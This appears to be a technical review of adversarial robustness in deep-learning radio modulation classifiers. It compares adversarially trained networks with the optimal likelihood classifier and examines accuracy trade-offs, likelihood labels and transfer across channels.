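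Start with the likelihood from the background section. Only the factor for symbol $n$ depends on $r_n$, and each exponential in that factor grows as $r_n$ approaches its point. Differentiating the logarithm gives

$$\nabla_{r_n}\log p(\mathbf r\mid i)=\frac{2}{N_0}\big(\hat s_i(r_n)-r_n\big),\qquad \hat s_i(r_n)=\frac{\sum_m s_{i,m}\,e^{-|r_n-s_{i,m}|^2/N_0}}{\sum_m e^{-|r_n-s_{i,m}|^2/N_0}}$$

Here $\hat s_i(r_n)$ is the expected transmitted point, given the received symbol $r_n$ and assuming modulation $i$. At high SNR it is practically the nearest point of that modulation. The gradient points from the received symbol to the expected point, as Maroto and colleagues describe.

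A classifier, however, outputs class probabilities, and FGSM follows their gradient. For target class $k$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\nabla_{r_n}\log P(k\mid\mathbf r)=\frac{2}{N_0}\big(1-P(k\mid\mathbf r)\big)\,d_n,\qquad d_n=\hat s_k(r_n)-\sum_{j\neq k}\pi_j\,\hat s_j(r_n)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the probability of class $j$ if class $k$ is ruled out. The received point $r_n$ has dropped out of the difference. What remains is the direction from the point that the rival classes would expect to the point that class $k$ would expect. Moving a symbol closer to a BPSK point does not help if a rival has a point in the same place.

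For the QPSK signal, the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. For a symbol near the QPSK point (0.71, 0.71), the nearest BPSK point is (1, 0), so the likelihood gradient points in the direction (0.29, −0.71) plus a correction for the symbol's own noise. The class-probability gradient points in the same direction without the correction. Both point towards the in-phase axis, so the reported shift is consistent with either gradient.

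For the BPSK signal, the optimal perturbation differs from the adversarially trained network's, and its direction depends on the main rival modulation. If the rival is PAM4, both expected points lie on the in-phase axis, so their difference $d_n$ has no quadrature part. The optimal perturbation would then change only the in-phase values, which is the opposite of what the network's perturbation did. If the rival is 16QAM, its expected point lies above or below the axis, on the same side as the symbol's noise, so the difference pushes every symbol back towards the axis.

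The table gives the predictions for BPSK symbols at average power 1 and 20 dB SNR after the receiver filter. The second column is the average increase per symbol in the natural log-odds of BPSK over the rival. A smaller number means a closer rival.

| Direction followed | Log-odds per symbol | In-phase values | Quadrature values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of BPSK alone | – | Spread shrinks | Spread shrinks |
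| BPSK against PAM4 | 12.0 | Pulled towards ±0.90 | No change |
| BPSK against 16QAM | 8.7 | Small outward shift, same spread | Spread shrinks |
| BPSK against 64QAM | 4.2 | Pulled towards ±0.94, spread shrinks | Spread shrinks |
| Reported for the adversarially trained network | – | Spread not reduced | Spread shrinks |

The reported pattern matches the comparison with 16QAM, contradicts the one with PAM4, and half matches the other two. For the optimal classifier, 64QAM and 16QAM are also closer alternatives to BPSK than PAM4 is, because they have points near the BPSK points, whereas the nearest PAM4 point is 0.34 away. With a hundred symbols, the likelihood of 64QAM is greater than that of PAM4 by a factor of roughly $e^{780}$. An 8PSK constellation with points at 0 and 180 degrees would be closer still, with a log-likelihood gap of 1.4 per symbol. Its expected points are almost exactly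 the same as those of BPSK, so the gradient nearly vanishes, but the remainder also points towards the in-phase axis.

So the missing in-phase shrinkage may not be an exception. Maroto and colleagues expected both spreads to shrink based on the likelihood of BPSK alone, but their explanation also depends on the rival classes, since a small quadrature component rules out every class except BPSK and PAM4. However, a network may not weigh the rival classes as the optimal classifier does. On RML2016.10a, a public dataset with 11 modulations, they found that attacks typically changed the ordinary network's BPSK predictions to PAM4. If the adversarially trained network also separates BPSK mainly from PAM4, its perturbation does not match the optimal one, but the plots cannot show which rival class influenced the perturbation.

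### What the plots leave open

The plots show the symbols after the receiver filter, while the network takes the raw samples. At eight samples per symbol, as in Maroto and colleagues' first experiment on likelihood labels, 1,024 samples carry 128 symbols, and the filter keeps one eighth of the directions in which the signal can change. At 20 dB SPR, a perturbation that spreads its energy evenly over all directions moves the symbols by about 0.035 on average, while one that passes the filter completely moves them by 0.1. The visible shift can therefore differ by a factor of 2.8 between two networks, even if their perturbations push the symbols in equally effective directions within the constellation plane.

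This affects the claim that the adversarially trained network's perturbation moved QPSK symbols further. Adversarial training may have made the network less sensitive to rapid changes between neighbouring samples, which the filter removes, without teaching it anything new about constellations. But the filter does not explain a consistent direction, so if nearly all the symbols move towards BPSK points, the network must contain some of the right structure. The same is true to a lesser degree of the ordinary network, whose QPSK plot shows a slight general shift. That would fit Allen-Zhu and Li's result that ordinary training finds most of the right feature and adds a small mixture of others.

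Sensitivity to what the filter removes is a fault. If all the modulations share one pulse shape, the removed part of each signal is pure noise, unrelated to the class. An ordinary network that responds to it has learned either accidental patterns in the training signals or artifacts of gradient descent. Similarly, Maroto Morales (2024) reports in his doctoral thesis, *The influence of data on adversarial robustness*, that ordinary networks learn spurious correlations in well-defined two-dimensional tasks because the input has so many dimensions. He adds that changing the training data, particularly the labels, can solve the problem.

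The FGSM step itself distorts the gradient, because it keeps only the sign of each entry. If the gradient's entries follow a Gaussian distribution, the step is at an angle of about 37 degrees to the gradient. The angle can be much larger when a few entries dominate. For example, if a tenth of the samples have meaningful gradient entries of size 1 and the rest have random entries of size 0.1, the meaningful entries hold 92% of the gradient's energy but only 10% of the FGSM step's energy. Part of the apparent randomness in the ordinary network's plots could come from this distortion.

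A fair comparison would apply the same FGSM step to the likelihood classifier. Maroto and colleagues write that one can obtain the ideal features this way, but their plots show only the networks' perturbations, with the BPSK points marked as the reference. In their later paper on likelihood labels, they attack the likelihood function to produce training labels for fading channels, but they do not return to the comparison of features.

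Perturbations also show what a classifier is sensitive to near one signal, which is not the same as what it relies on. The optimal classifier, for example, bases its decisions entirely on the distances between symbols and constellation points. But on a clean BPSK signal it is almost certain of the answer, so the factor $1-P(k\mid\mathbf r)$ and the gradient are both close to zero. FGSM scales even a tiny gradient up to full size, so the resulting plot shows how the classifier would react to classes it has almost ruled out.

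Vulnerability to small perturbations doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. Maroto and colleagues' March 2021 paper also tested a classical classifier based on high-order cumulants, which are averages of powers of the signal that take known values for each constellation. They used four modulations (BPSK, QPSK, 16QAM and 64QAM) and a 20-step attack.

| Classifier | No attack | 25 dB SPR | 20 dB SPR | 15 dB SPR |
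|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulants with logistic regression | 97.7% | 27.8% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| VT_CNN2_BF | 100% | 50.0% | 48.5% | 25.9% |
| ResNet | 100% | 39.3% | 27.9% | 15.2% |

The cumulant classifier did worse than both ordinary networks at every perturbation strength, although engineers derived its features from the constellations. Cumulants are fragile because their values differ so little between dense modulations. At average power 1, the usual fourth-order cumulant is −0.68 for 16QAM and −0.62 for 64QAM. By this report's own estimate, a perturbation to the symbols of a 16QAM signal at 20 dB SPR can shift this value by about 0.19, three times the difference between the two modulations. A network that had learned cumulants would therefore look non-robust even though its features were genuine properties of the modulation.

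The evidence is also narrow. It comes from one architecture, one target class and two signals, and Maroto and colleagues do not report whether networks trained from other random starting weights behave alike. Chance variation between symbols is a minor problem because each plot contains many symbols. The published version of SafeAMC also does not give the adversarially trained network's accuracy on the simulated dataset. The ordinary network reaches 100% there, so the optimal classifier must make almost no errors. Lower accuracy in the adversarially trained network would therefore count against alignment, even if its perturbations looked good.

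The choice of channel limits the evidence most for the claim that the features hold up on new channels. The simulated channel never rotates the constellation, so a BPSK signal always has a small quadrature component. The adversarially trained network's perturbation strengthened this property. A 90-degree rotation moves all of a BPSK signal's energy into the quadrature component, so a network that recognises BPSK by a small quadrature component would fail, as the likelihood classifier does when it assumes the wrong phase.

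### Attribution studies

Other researchers have used attribution methods to study modulation classifiers. These methods assign each part of the input or of a layer a share of the network's output. An early example, *Visualizing Deep Learning-based Radio Modulation Classifier* (2020), applied Grad-CAM, a method from image recognition. Grad-CAM uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer to draw a heat map of the parts of the input that favour the predicted class.

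*RobustRMC* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to an independent replication. It visualises convolutional and recurrent networks for radio modulation classification. According to *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), it shows that adversarial training helps models "refocus on key feature regions" and so improves robustness. This supports the view that adversarial training changes what networks respond to, but it doesn't show that they move towards the optimal detector, which has no fixed key regions for PSK and QAM signals. The detector's log-likelihood is a sum with one term per symbol, and the most informative symbols are those where the transmitter happened to send a constellation point that the rival modulation lacks, so their positions vary between recordings. A heat map concentrated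 on the same part of every recording would therefore be evidence against alignment with the optimal detector.

Dong and colleagues used attribution to defend a network against attacks. For each sample position in attacked signals from RML2016.10a, they estimated a Shapley value, which is the position's average contribution to the output over all possible subsets of the other positions. Computing it exactly would take far too long, so they approximated it from gradients along paths between the signal and reference signals, as an earlier paper, *Information Importance-Aware Defense against Adversarial Attack for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2024), had done. They then summed the values over 330 labelled signals and fine-tuned the network on attacked signals from which they had removed the positions with the most negative totals.

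The fine-tuned network resisted attacks better than one fine-tuned without the removal, so the totals are informative about the attack. They are little help in judging alignment with the optimal detector, because summing by position mixes symbols of all kinds and the optimal detector's own totals should be about equal across positions. Shapley values add up to the network's output minus a baseline, so a successful attack on the true class must lower their sum. A fall in the values is therefore expected as attacks grow stronger, though Dong and colleagues, who report such a fall, take it as evidence that Shapley values are a good indicator.

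A closer test would describe the network in terms of known signal statistics. Dong and colleagues mention one such method, which combines traditional signal features with a decision tree that imitates the classifier. The survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a modulation classifier in which one network estimates a list of predefined physical properties from the signal and another chooses the modulation from that list alone. For most other classifiers, the survey proposes explanation tools but gives no results from applying them.

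Xiao and colleagues also describe ways to check an explanation. One is to mask the inputs it marks as important, or add noise to them, and see whether the output changes accordingly. Another is to test whether the explanation stays the same for similar inputs or after retraining. They cite work in which activation maps made models look interpretable, although the models relied too heavily on power-related cues and lost accuracy sharply under practical impairments. None of the attribution work described here compares an adversarially trained network with the likelihood classifier, so the constellation plots remain the only direct evidence for the alignment claim.

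### A numerical alignment score

In the preprint, Maroto and colleagues say that one can measure the correlation by comparing a network's perturbations with their theoretical counterparts, but they give no number. The derivation above suggests one. Write the receiver filter as a matrix $H$ that turns the samples $x$ into symbols, $\mathbf r=Hx$. For the usual matched pair of filters, the rows of $H$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. In terms of the raw samples, the optimal classifier's gradient then has the direction $H^{\mathsf T}d$, where $d$ collects the differences $d_n$ for all symbols. Let $g$ be the gradient of the network's log-odds for the same class. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

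$$A=\frac{g\cdot H^{\mathsf T}d}{\|g\|\,\|d\|}=\sqrt{\rho}\;c,\qquad \rho=\frac{\|Hg\|^2}{\|g\|^2},\qquad c=\frac{Hg\cdot d}{\|Hg\|\,\|d\|}$$

The quantity $\rho$ is the share of the gradient's energy that passes the receiver filter, and $c$ measures whether the part that passes points in the right direction in the constellation plane. The plots show the combined effect of both. A network with $\rho=0.125$ and $c=0.8$ has a score of 0.28, for example, and one with $\rho=0.8$ and $c=0.3$ has a score of 0.27. In a plot for the first network, the symbols would move only a little, but mostly in the right direction. They would move more in a plot for the second, even though that network's use of the constellation is much further from the optimal rule.

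For a random gradient, with 128 symbols and eight samples per symbol, $\rho$ is about 0.125 and $c$ averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.06. Values of $c$ well above this range would show that a network uses some of the right structure. The sign step does not affect the score, because the score uses the gradient itself. Using log-odds removes the factor that makes the optimal gradient vanish on clear signals. Even so, signals near the boundary between two classes are more informative, because the rival class is unambiguous there.

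Testing the alignment claim would require averaging $\rho$ and $c$ over many signals, all target classes and several training runs. It would also require control networks trained in the ordinary way with added noise or a penalty on large weights, because either might smooth the gradient and raise $\rho$ as much as adversarial training does. If adversarial training raised $c$ above its level in the controls, it would have moved the network closer to the optimal rule. If it raised only $\rho$, the network would have learned to ignore what the receiver filter removes, which is useful but much weaker than what SafeAMC claims.

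The score doesn't show which features a network relies on, because gradients measure only sensitivity. It would help to intervene directly by taking the symbols of a QPSK signal, adding the part of a BPSK signal that the filter removes, and seeing which class the network chooses. The optimal classifier would always choose QPSK. A similar approach works for rotation. On a channel with a known phase shift, the optimal reference $d$ rotates with the constellation. A network whose gradient also rotates measures distances relative to the constellation it receives, while one whose gradient stays fixed has learned where the points lay in the training data.

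## What adversarial training costs in accuracy, and what likelihood labels add

On a known channel, no classifier makes fewer errors on clean signals than the likelihood classifier. If adversarial training brought a network closer to that classifier in every respect, clean accuracy should rise, or at least not fall. In Maroto and colleagues' experiments it falls, in some cases by more than 25 percentage points. A fall alone does not refute the alignment claim, because a robust classifier can use the optimal feature with a different threshold, as the Gaussian examples showed. But a fall this large needs an explanation, and whether it is evidence against the claim depends on what that explanation is.

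### The cost on RML2018.01a

Maroto and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost with adversarial training on RML2018.01a, a public dataset with 24 modulations and SNRs from −20 to 30 dB. They trained two networks on a million signals, with either ordinary or adversarial training. The accuracy figures are averages over all SNRs, including signals too noisy for any classifier to identify.

| Network | Attack in training | Clean | 25 dB SPR | 20 dB SPR | 15 dB SPR |
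|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT_CNN2_BF | None | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| VT_CNN2_BF | 20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| VT_CNN2_BF | 15 dB | 32.4% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| ResNet | None | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet | 20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
| ResNet | 15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

Adversarial training at 20 dB raised the ResNet's accuracy by 14.8 points under a 20 dB attack but lowered it by 24.7 points on clean signals. The adversarially trained ResNet would therefore be more accurate overall only if an attacker perturbed more than about 62% of the signals. For VT_CNN2_BF, which gained 20.0 points and lost 8.0, the break-even share is about 29%.

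With ordinary training, the ResNet was 15.6 points more accurate than the smaller VT_CNN2_BF. After adversarial training at 20 dB, the ResNet was 1.1 points less accurate than VT_CNN2_BF on clean signals. Adversarial training removed whatever the larger network had learned beyond the smaller one, or prevented its use.

Training with stronger attacks helped only one of the networks. Training at 15 dB made VT_CNN2_BF more robust at every attack strength tested but lowered its clean accuracy by another 4.8 points. It made the ResNet less accurate in every test, even against 15 dB attacks. Maroto and colleagues conclude that the strength of the training attack is a setting to tune, like a learning rate.

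### When the attack changes the right answer

One explanation for the lost accuracy is that a perturbation at an SPR of 20 dB is too strong for dense constellations. By the calculation in the background section, it can move 16QAM points about halfway to the nearest 64QAM points. Moving them all the way takes an SPR of 14 dB. The calculation ignores noise and limits only the perturbation's average power, not its size at each sample.

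The table extends the calculation to other pairs, under the same assumptions. It gives the SPR at which an attacker can move the denser constellation all the way onto the sparser one, and the SPR at which an attacker can make the two meet in the middle. At the second SPR, no classifier can do better than guessing between the two, as the theory section showed.

| Pair | Full move | Meeting halfway |
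|---|---|---|
| 64QAM and 16QAM | 13.2 dB | 19.2 dB |
| 32PSK and 16PSK | 17.2 dB | 23.2 dB |
| 256QAM and 64QAM | 19.3 dB | 25.3 dB |

A 20 dB attack is thus slightly too weak to merge 16QAM with 64QAM, but it easily merges the other two pairs. Eleven of the 24 modulations in RML2018.01a have sixteen or more constellation points. The ResNet's accuracy loss of 24.7 percentage points is equivalent to losing about six classes at every SNR, so merged classes could account for much of it.

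The errors that Maroto and colleagues report in their preprint for the smaller dataset RML2016.10a fit this explanation. After adversarial training, VT_CNN2_BF could no longer tell 16QAM from 64QAM and, they write, behaved "like a constant classifier" on the pair. The likelihood formula would produce a similar error. A symbol halfway between a 16QAM point and a 64QAM point fits both equally well, but at low noise the factor $1/M_i$ favours 16QAM by 4 to 1. The optimal classifier for unattacked signals would therefore call both modulations 16QAM if an attacker moved their symbols to these halfway points. Maroto and colleagues propose limiting the perturbation separately for each modulation but do not test this.

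Real attacks use only part of their power to move symbols. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared the spectra of signals and attacks on RML2016.10a. Signal energy was concentrated at low frequencies, while attack energy was spread widely. For 16QAM, a low-pass filter removed about 44% of the attack's energy and 31% of the signal's. The thresholds in the table therefore understate the power an attacker needs, but only by about 1 dB if this filter is a fair guide.

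Merged classes would make the loss of accuracy compatible with alignment to the optimal detector. If an attack really turns one modulation into another, a network that stops separating the two does as well as possible under attack and loses only clean accuracy. But if this explains the loss, it should be impossible to raise both clean and robust accuracy by much at the same attack strength, unless training had also gone wrong in some other way.

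### Overfitting, network size and fragile features

Maroto and colleagues attribute the harm that stronger training attacks did to the ResNet to overfitting. A large network can memorise its training signals along with their perturbations, and then do badly on new ones. This is plausible, but overfitting would make accuracy much higher on attacked training signals than on attacked test signals, and they report only test accuracy. Training may instead have failed to find a good solution, as happened with strong attacks in Bhagoji and colleagues' image experiments.

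The opposite problem is a network too small to fit all the perturbed signals. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, adversarially trained two transformers, one with about 802,000 parameters and one with 231,000. They tested both on signals from RML2016.10a at 10 dB SNR and set the attack's power relative to the noise. Converted to SPR, their results are:

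| Transformer | 40 dB SPR | 30 dB SPR | 20 dB SPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 86.3% | 82.2% | 63.1% |
| Compact | 78.8% | 74.5% | 50.8% |

The gap grows from 7.5 to 12.3 points as the attack gets stronger, which suggests that robustness needs more capacity than ordinary accuracy. However, the comparison doesn't include a pair of models trained without adversarial training, so part of the gap may come from size alone. Capacity alone also cannot explain the SafeAMC results, since the ResNet lost three times as much clean accuracy as VT_CNN2_BF and ended at nearly the same level.

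Adversarial training may also discard statistics that are genuine but fragile. The cumulant classifier in the previous section shows that such statistics exist, since it was less robust than both ordinary networks. Maroto and colleagues explain the difference by how cumulants average over a signal. White noise is independent from sample to sample and largely averages out, whereas an adversarial perturbation follows the signal and adds up. The classifier's 25.0% accuracy at 20 dB SPR is what it would score if it recognised only one of the four modulations.

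Attacks can also distort the distances to constellation points that the optimal detector relies on. In *Adversarial Robust ViT-based Automatic Modulation Recognition in Practical Deep Learning-based Wireless Systems*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn that classical methods based on the mean or variance of these distances therefore fail under attack. They give this as a reason to study networks, but report no measurements for such methods. If adversarial training makes a network give up fragile but informative statistics, as the robust filter gave up the hundred weak samples in the theory section, the lost accuracy is evidence against alignment with the optimal detector.

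### How likelihood labels work

In 2022, Maroto and colleagues tried to reduce the accuracy lost to adversarial training by changing the training labels. Ordinary labels treat the modulation as certain, so a signal is labeled 64QAM even when noise has made it look more like 256QAM. The likelihood classifier gives a probability for each modulation, and in a simulation it can be run on every training signal because the channel is known. The network learns to reproduce these probabilities, a method known as distillation. After training, it no longer needs the likelihood formula or knowledge of the channel.

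For ordinary training, the procedure has three steps:

1. Simulate a transmission and keep a record of the filter and the noise level.
2. Pass the received signal through the matching receiver filter and compute the probability of each modulation.
3. Train the network on the raw samples, with these probabilities as the target instead of a single correct class.

The second step assumes that the code uses Bayes' rule and not the faulty printed formula that the background section described.

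For adversarial training, Maroto and colleagues compute the label from the perturbed signal, which addresses the problem of attacks that change the right answer. If the attack has pushed a 64QAM signal towards 16QAM, the label shifts towards 16QAM too, and the loss no longer penalizes the network for matching the optimal classifier. The likelihood formula assumes Gaussian noise, so they treat the perturbation as additional noise and add its power to the power of the channel noise. This is a rough approximation because an attack is not random.

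The likelihood formula covers only Gaussian noise, so fading requires a workaround. In ordinary training, the researchers remove the simulated fading from the signal before computing the label. They cannot do this with an attacked signal, because the attacker adds the perturbation after the channel. Instead, they attack the likelihood classifier on the signal without fading and use the resulting probabilities as the label. The label therefore reflects a different perturbation from the one the network sees. It indicates how far an attack of this size could confuse the optimal classifier, rather than what the attack on the network did.

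Maroto and colleagues use a control condition to separate the possible benefit of removing misleading examples from that of teaching the network to be uncertain, as likelihood labels do. They keep the ordinary labels but discard every training signal whose most probable modulation is not the true one. In adversarial training, they apply this check to the perturbed signal.

### What the labels add

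They trained a ResNet on 234,000 simulated signals from 20 modulations and tested it on 26,000 others, with attacks at 20 dB SPR. Likelihood labels were available for 14 modulations, and the other six, including analogue AM and FM, kept their ordinary labels. The table gives clean and robust accuracy in percent, with the spread they report, though they do not state the number of training runs. "Varied transmitter" means the number of samples per symbol and the pulse shape also varied.

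| Training | AWGN: clean | AWGN: robust | Varied transmitter: clean | Varied transmitter: robust | Fading: clean | Fading: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.9 ± 0.02 | 19.5 ± 0.3 | 85.8 ± 0.1 | 20.6 ± 1.1 | 78.3 ± 0.02 | 18.9 ± 1.8 |
| Ordinary, filtered | 86.3 ± 0.5 | 24.6 ± 1.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 | 22.8 ± 0.9 | 78.1 ± 0.04 | 19.0 ± 3.0 |
| Ordinary, likelihood labels | 86.6 ± 0.3 | 27.3 ± 0.5 | 86.6 ± 0.2 | 24.1 ± 2.7 | 78.4 ± 0.2 | 20.0 ± 1.6 |
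| Adversarial | 57.4 ± 3.1 | 54.7 ± 2.7 | 59.6 ± 6.4 | 55.5 ± 3.6 | 50.7 ± 2.5 | 47.2 ± 2.5 |
| Adversarial, filtered | 64.5 ± 0.6 | 58.4 ± 0.6 | 65.0 ± 1.2 | 59.2 ± 1.3 | 48.5 ± 0.5 | 45.6 ± 0.6 |
| Adversarial, likelihood labels | 67.0 ± 1.0 | 59.4 ± 0.3 | 66.3 ± 1.7 | 59.7 ± 1.3 | 54.1 ± 0.6 | 46.9 ± 0.2 |

On AWGN, adversarial training with ordinary labels lowers clean accuracy by 28.5 points. Likelihood labels recover 9.7 of those points and raise robust accuracy by 4.7. The attack strength, network and simulated channel are the same in both cases, so at least a third of the loss was avoidable. Merged classes can fully explain the loss only if the harm came from the labels. The network may have lost accuracy because it was trained on labels that the attack had made wrong.

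The control supports this reading. In adversarial training, filtering alone accounts for 7.1 of the 9.7 points gained in clean accuracy and 3.7 of the 4.7 points gained in robust accuracy. In ordinary training, where noise is the only source of misleading labels, it adds only 0.5 points of clean accuracy. Either the attack creates most of the misleading labels, or adversarial training is much more sensitive to them than ordinary training is. Maroto and colleagues favour the second explanation, citing work on images that links label noise to adversarial vulnerability.

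The uncertainty in likelihood labels adds little beyond filtering. Compared with filtering, likelihood labels raise clean accuracy by 2.5 points on AWGN and by 1.2 points with varied transmitters, where the difference is no larger than the spread. At least in adversarial training without fading, Maroto and colleagues' tables support removing wrong labels more strongly than learning to be uncertain, which they present as the main lesson.

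Under fading, likelihood labels raise clean accuracy by 3.4 points but do not make the network more robust than ordinary labels do, and filtering appears to do slight harm. A second control, which used labels computed from the signal before any attack, reached 49.0% clean and 45.1% robust accuracy. Labels that reflect an attack are therefore better than labels that ignore it.

Maroto and colleagues say that the gains carry over to settings where the receiver does not know the channel. Their experiments support this for clean accuracy, but they are not evidence that the features hold up on new channels, because the training data included every kind of channel in the test, including Rayleigh and Rician. The experiments do show that labels from a simplified channel can help on a more complicated one.

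### What the labels imply for alignment

Labels from the optimal detector add almost ten points on AWGN. They should add little if adversarial training already led networks to that detector's statistics, so the ordinary adversarially trained network must have been well short of the optimal rule. However, the filtering result suggests that wrong labels held it back more than the perturbations did.

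Without adversarial training, a network given likelihood labels learns to reproduce the optimal classifier's probabilities on the training signals. It reaches 86.6% accuracy on AWGN but falls to 27.3% under attack. A network can therefore imitate the optimal classifier's answers without responding to changes in the signal as that classifier would, so even close agreement on clean signals is weak evidence that two classifiers use the same features. It is unknown whether likelihood labels improve the features themselves.

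Soft labels may also help for reasons unrelated to likelihood. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues tested several methods that train a compact transformer on the output probabilities of a larger, adversarially trained one. The larger network had no information about constellations beyond what it learned from examples. The differences they report imply that these methods beat plain adversarial training by about 3 points under a PGD attack at 20 dB SPR, and that two of them beat it by about 7 points under a one-step attack. These gains are comparable to the 4.7 points of robust accuracy from likelihood labels on AWGN, although the dataset and the networks differ. Comparing both kinds of label on the same signals could show whether the information from the optimal detector matters.

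The most useful missing figure is the likelihood classifier's accuracy on the test signals, with and without an attack. If it also scored about 60% under attack, the network trained on its labels would already be close to the best possible. If it scored 80%, the network would have failed to learn much of what the labels contained.

An original estimate suggests that no classifier could average more than about 84% clean accuracy in the AWGN experiment, if the SNR levels from −6 to 18 dB are equally common. Each signal has 128 symbols with eight samples each, so the receiver filter improves the SNR by 9 dB, to 27 dB at the highest SNR level. Even then, neighbouring points in 128PSK are only 0.049 apart, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.032 on each axis. The noise blurs the points into a continuous ring, so 128PSK looks the same as 256PSK. At the lowest SNR, none of the six PSK schemes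 with eight or more points can be told apart. The 84% limit accounts only for this confusion among PSK schemes, and confusion among the QAM schemes lowers it further.

Yet the ordinary network reaches 85.9%. Maroto and colleagues may define SNR so that a given value means less noise than this estimate assumes. Otherwise the network must use some regularity in the simulated signals that the likelihood formula leaves out, and part of the accuracy lost to adversarial training is beyond what the optimal detector could reach. Running the likelihood classifier on the same test signals would show which explanation is right.

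### The cost in newer work

Results from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm that making classifiers more robust still lowers their accuracy on clean signals. Zhao and colleagues (2025) modified adversarial training in *Design method for signal modulation recognition oriented to adversarial robustness*. Their method raised robustness by an average of 7.07% over three attacks, but its clean accuracy was 1.61% lower than that of standard adversarial training. *Design and Verification of Robust Modulation Recognition Framework Under Blind Adversarial Attacks* lists lower accuracy on clean samples among the drawbacks of existing defences. The same trade-off is common in image recognition, although *Robust Alignment* (2026) cites theoretical work that gives reason to doubt it is inevitable.

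How much adversarial training reduces accuracy depends partly on the training objective. Maroto and colleagues train only on attacked signals. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues weight clean and attacked signals equally, and *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) describes an adjustable weight for balancing the two. Including clean signals should make the drop in accuracy smaller, so results from studies with different objectives are not directly comparable.

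Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, tested defenses on RML2018.01a, using only signals at 10 dB SNR. They trained a network to reconstruct clean signals from noisy ones and placed it in front of an ordinary classifier. This combination reached 70.0% accuracy on clean signals, a relative gain of 10.2% over an adversarially trained ResNet, which must therefore have reached about 63.5%. Clean accuracy was 80.4% with the lightest denoising they tried, and was still rising as the denoising got lighter. The undefended classifier was presumably at least that accurate, so adversarial training would have lowered clean accuracy by about 17 points or more.

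Denoising has a similar trade-off. As Liu and colleagues made the denoising stronger, clean accuracy fell from 80.4% to 37.7%, while accuracy under their strongest PGD attack rose from 34.1% to a peak of 39.8% and then declined. Their comparison probably also overstates the denoiser's robustness. At the setting they chose, accuracy was 42.3% under PGD but 46.7% under AutoAttack at the same strength, even though AutoAttack combines four methods and is normally the harder test. This suggests that they computed the attacks against the classifier alone, and an attacker who also knew about the denoiser might do much better.

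Their adversarially trained ResNet, which had learned from PGD attacks, fell to 30.2% accuracy under DeepFool and 32.1% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which search for small perturbations differently. Bamdad, Owfi and Afghah (2025), in *Adaptive Meta-learning-based Adversarial Training for Robust Automatic Modulation Classification*, also found that adversarially trained classifiers remain weak against unfamiliar attacks. Adversarial training still helped somewhat, since these classifiers needed 30 labelled signals per class to adapt to a new attack, compared with 60 for an ordinarily trained one. But if it had taught the network the optimal detector's statistics, one would expect the benefit to depend mainly on the size of a perturbation and much less on the method that produced it.

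The highest accuracies come from recorded signals. Li and colleagues collected more than 30 million samples with 21 modulations, indoors and outdoors, partly because they consider the RML datasets unreliable. They found that some signals in RML2016.10a contain only noise and that RML2018.01a does not state its sampling rate, which is needed to run the exact likelihood classifier for comparison. With ordinary training, their transformer classified 92.6% of outdoor signals correctly, but only 11.7% under a ten-step attack. With adversarial training adapted to recorded noise, they report maximum accuracies of 94.2% without an attack and 71.2% with one. These maxima may come from different networks or conditions, so they don't rule out a loss of accuracy from adversarial training. The 71.2% does show that the 30% accuracy under attack on RML2018.01a is not a general limit for modulation classifiers.

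## Modulation classifiers moved to a different channel

The strict form of the transfer claim can be tested by training one network ordinarily and another adversarially on signals from the same channel, then testing both on unattacked signals from a different channel. If the claim is true, the adversarially trained network will lose less accuracy. Several groups have tested ordinary networks this way, and the networks lost enough accuracy that even a partial remedy would be useful.

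### How much ordinary networks lose

Most of the measurements come from simulated signals. *Learning the unknown* (Perenda, Rajendran and colleagues, 2021) simulated 20 modulations on AWGN, Rayleigh and Rician channels and averaged the accuracy over SNRs from −6 to 18 dB. *DKDNet* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 11 modulations on AWGN and six fading channels. *An Uncertainty-Driven Hybrid Deep Learning Approach for Broad-Coverage RF Modulation Recognition* (Safak, Yerdeyatar and colleagues, 2026) simulated 14 classes and gave the network spectrograms, which show the signal's power over time and frequency, instead of raw samples.

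Tests on recorded signals are rarer. In *Signal Classification Recovery Across Domains Using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Ali, Li and Zhang (2025) sent four modulations between two radios placed side by side, then used the received signals to test networks trained on simulated signals.

The table's last column gives the accuracy of a network trained on the new channel, and a dash marks a missing figure.

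| Study and network | Trained on | Tested on | Training channel | New channel | Trained on new channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perenda and colleagues, ResNet | Rayleigh | Rayleigh with other echoes | 79.2% | 73.5% | – |
| Perenda and colleagues, ResNeXt | Rayleigh | Rician | 80.4% | 72.3% | – |
| Perenda and colleagues, ResNeXt | Rayleigh | AWGN | 80.4% | 53.1% | – |
| Safak and colleagues, 20 dB SNR | AWGN | Rayleigh | 87.4% | 80.0% | 84.6% |
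| Wang and colleagues, 0 dB SNR and above | AWGN | Mild Rician | – | 47.4% | – |
| Ali and colleagues, 18 dB SNR | Simulated Rician | Recordings | 97.3% | 48.9% | 88.9% |

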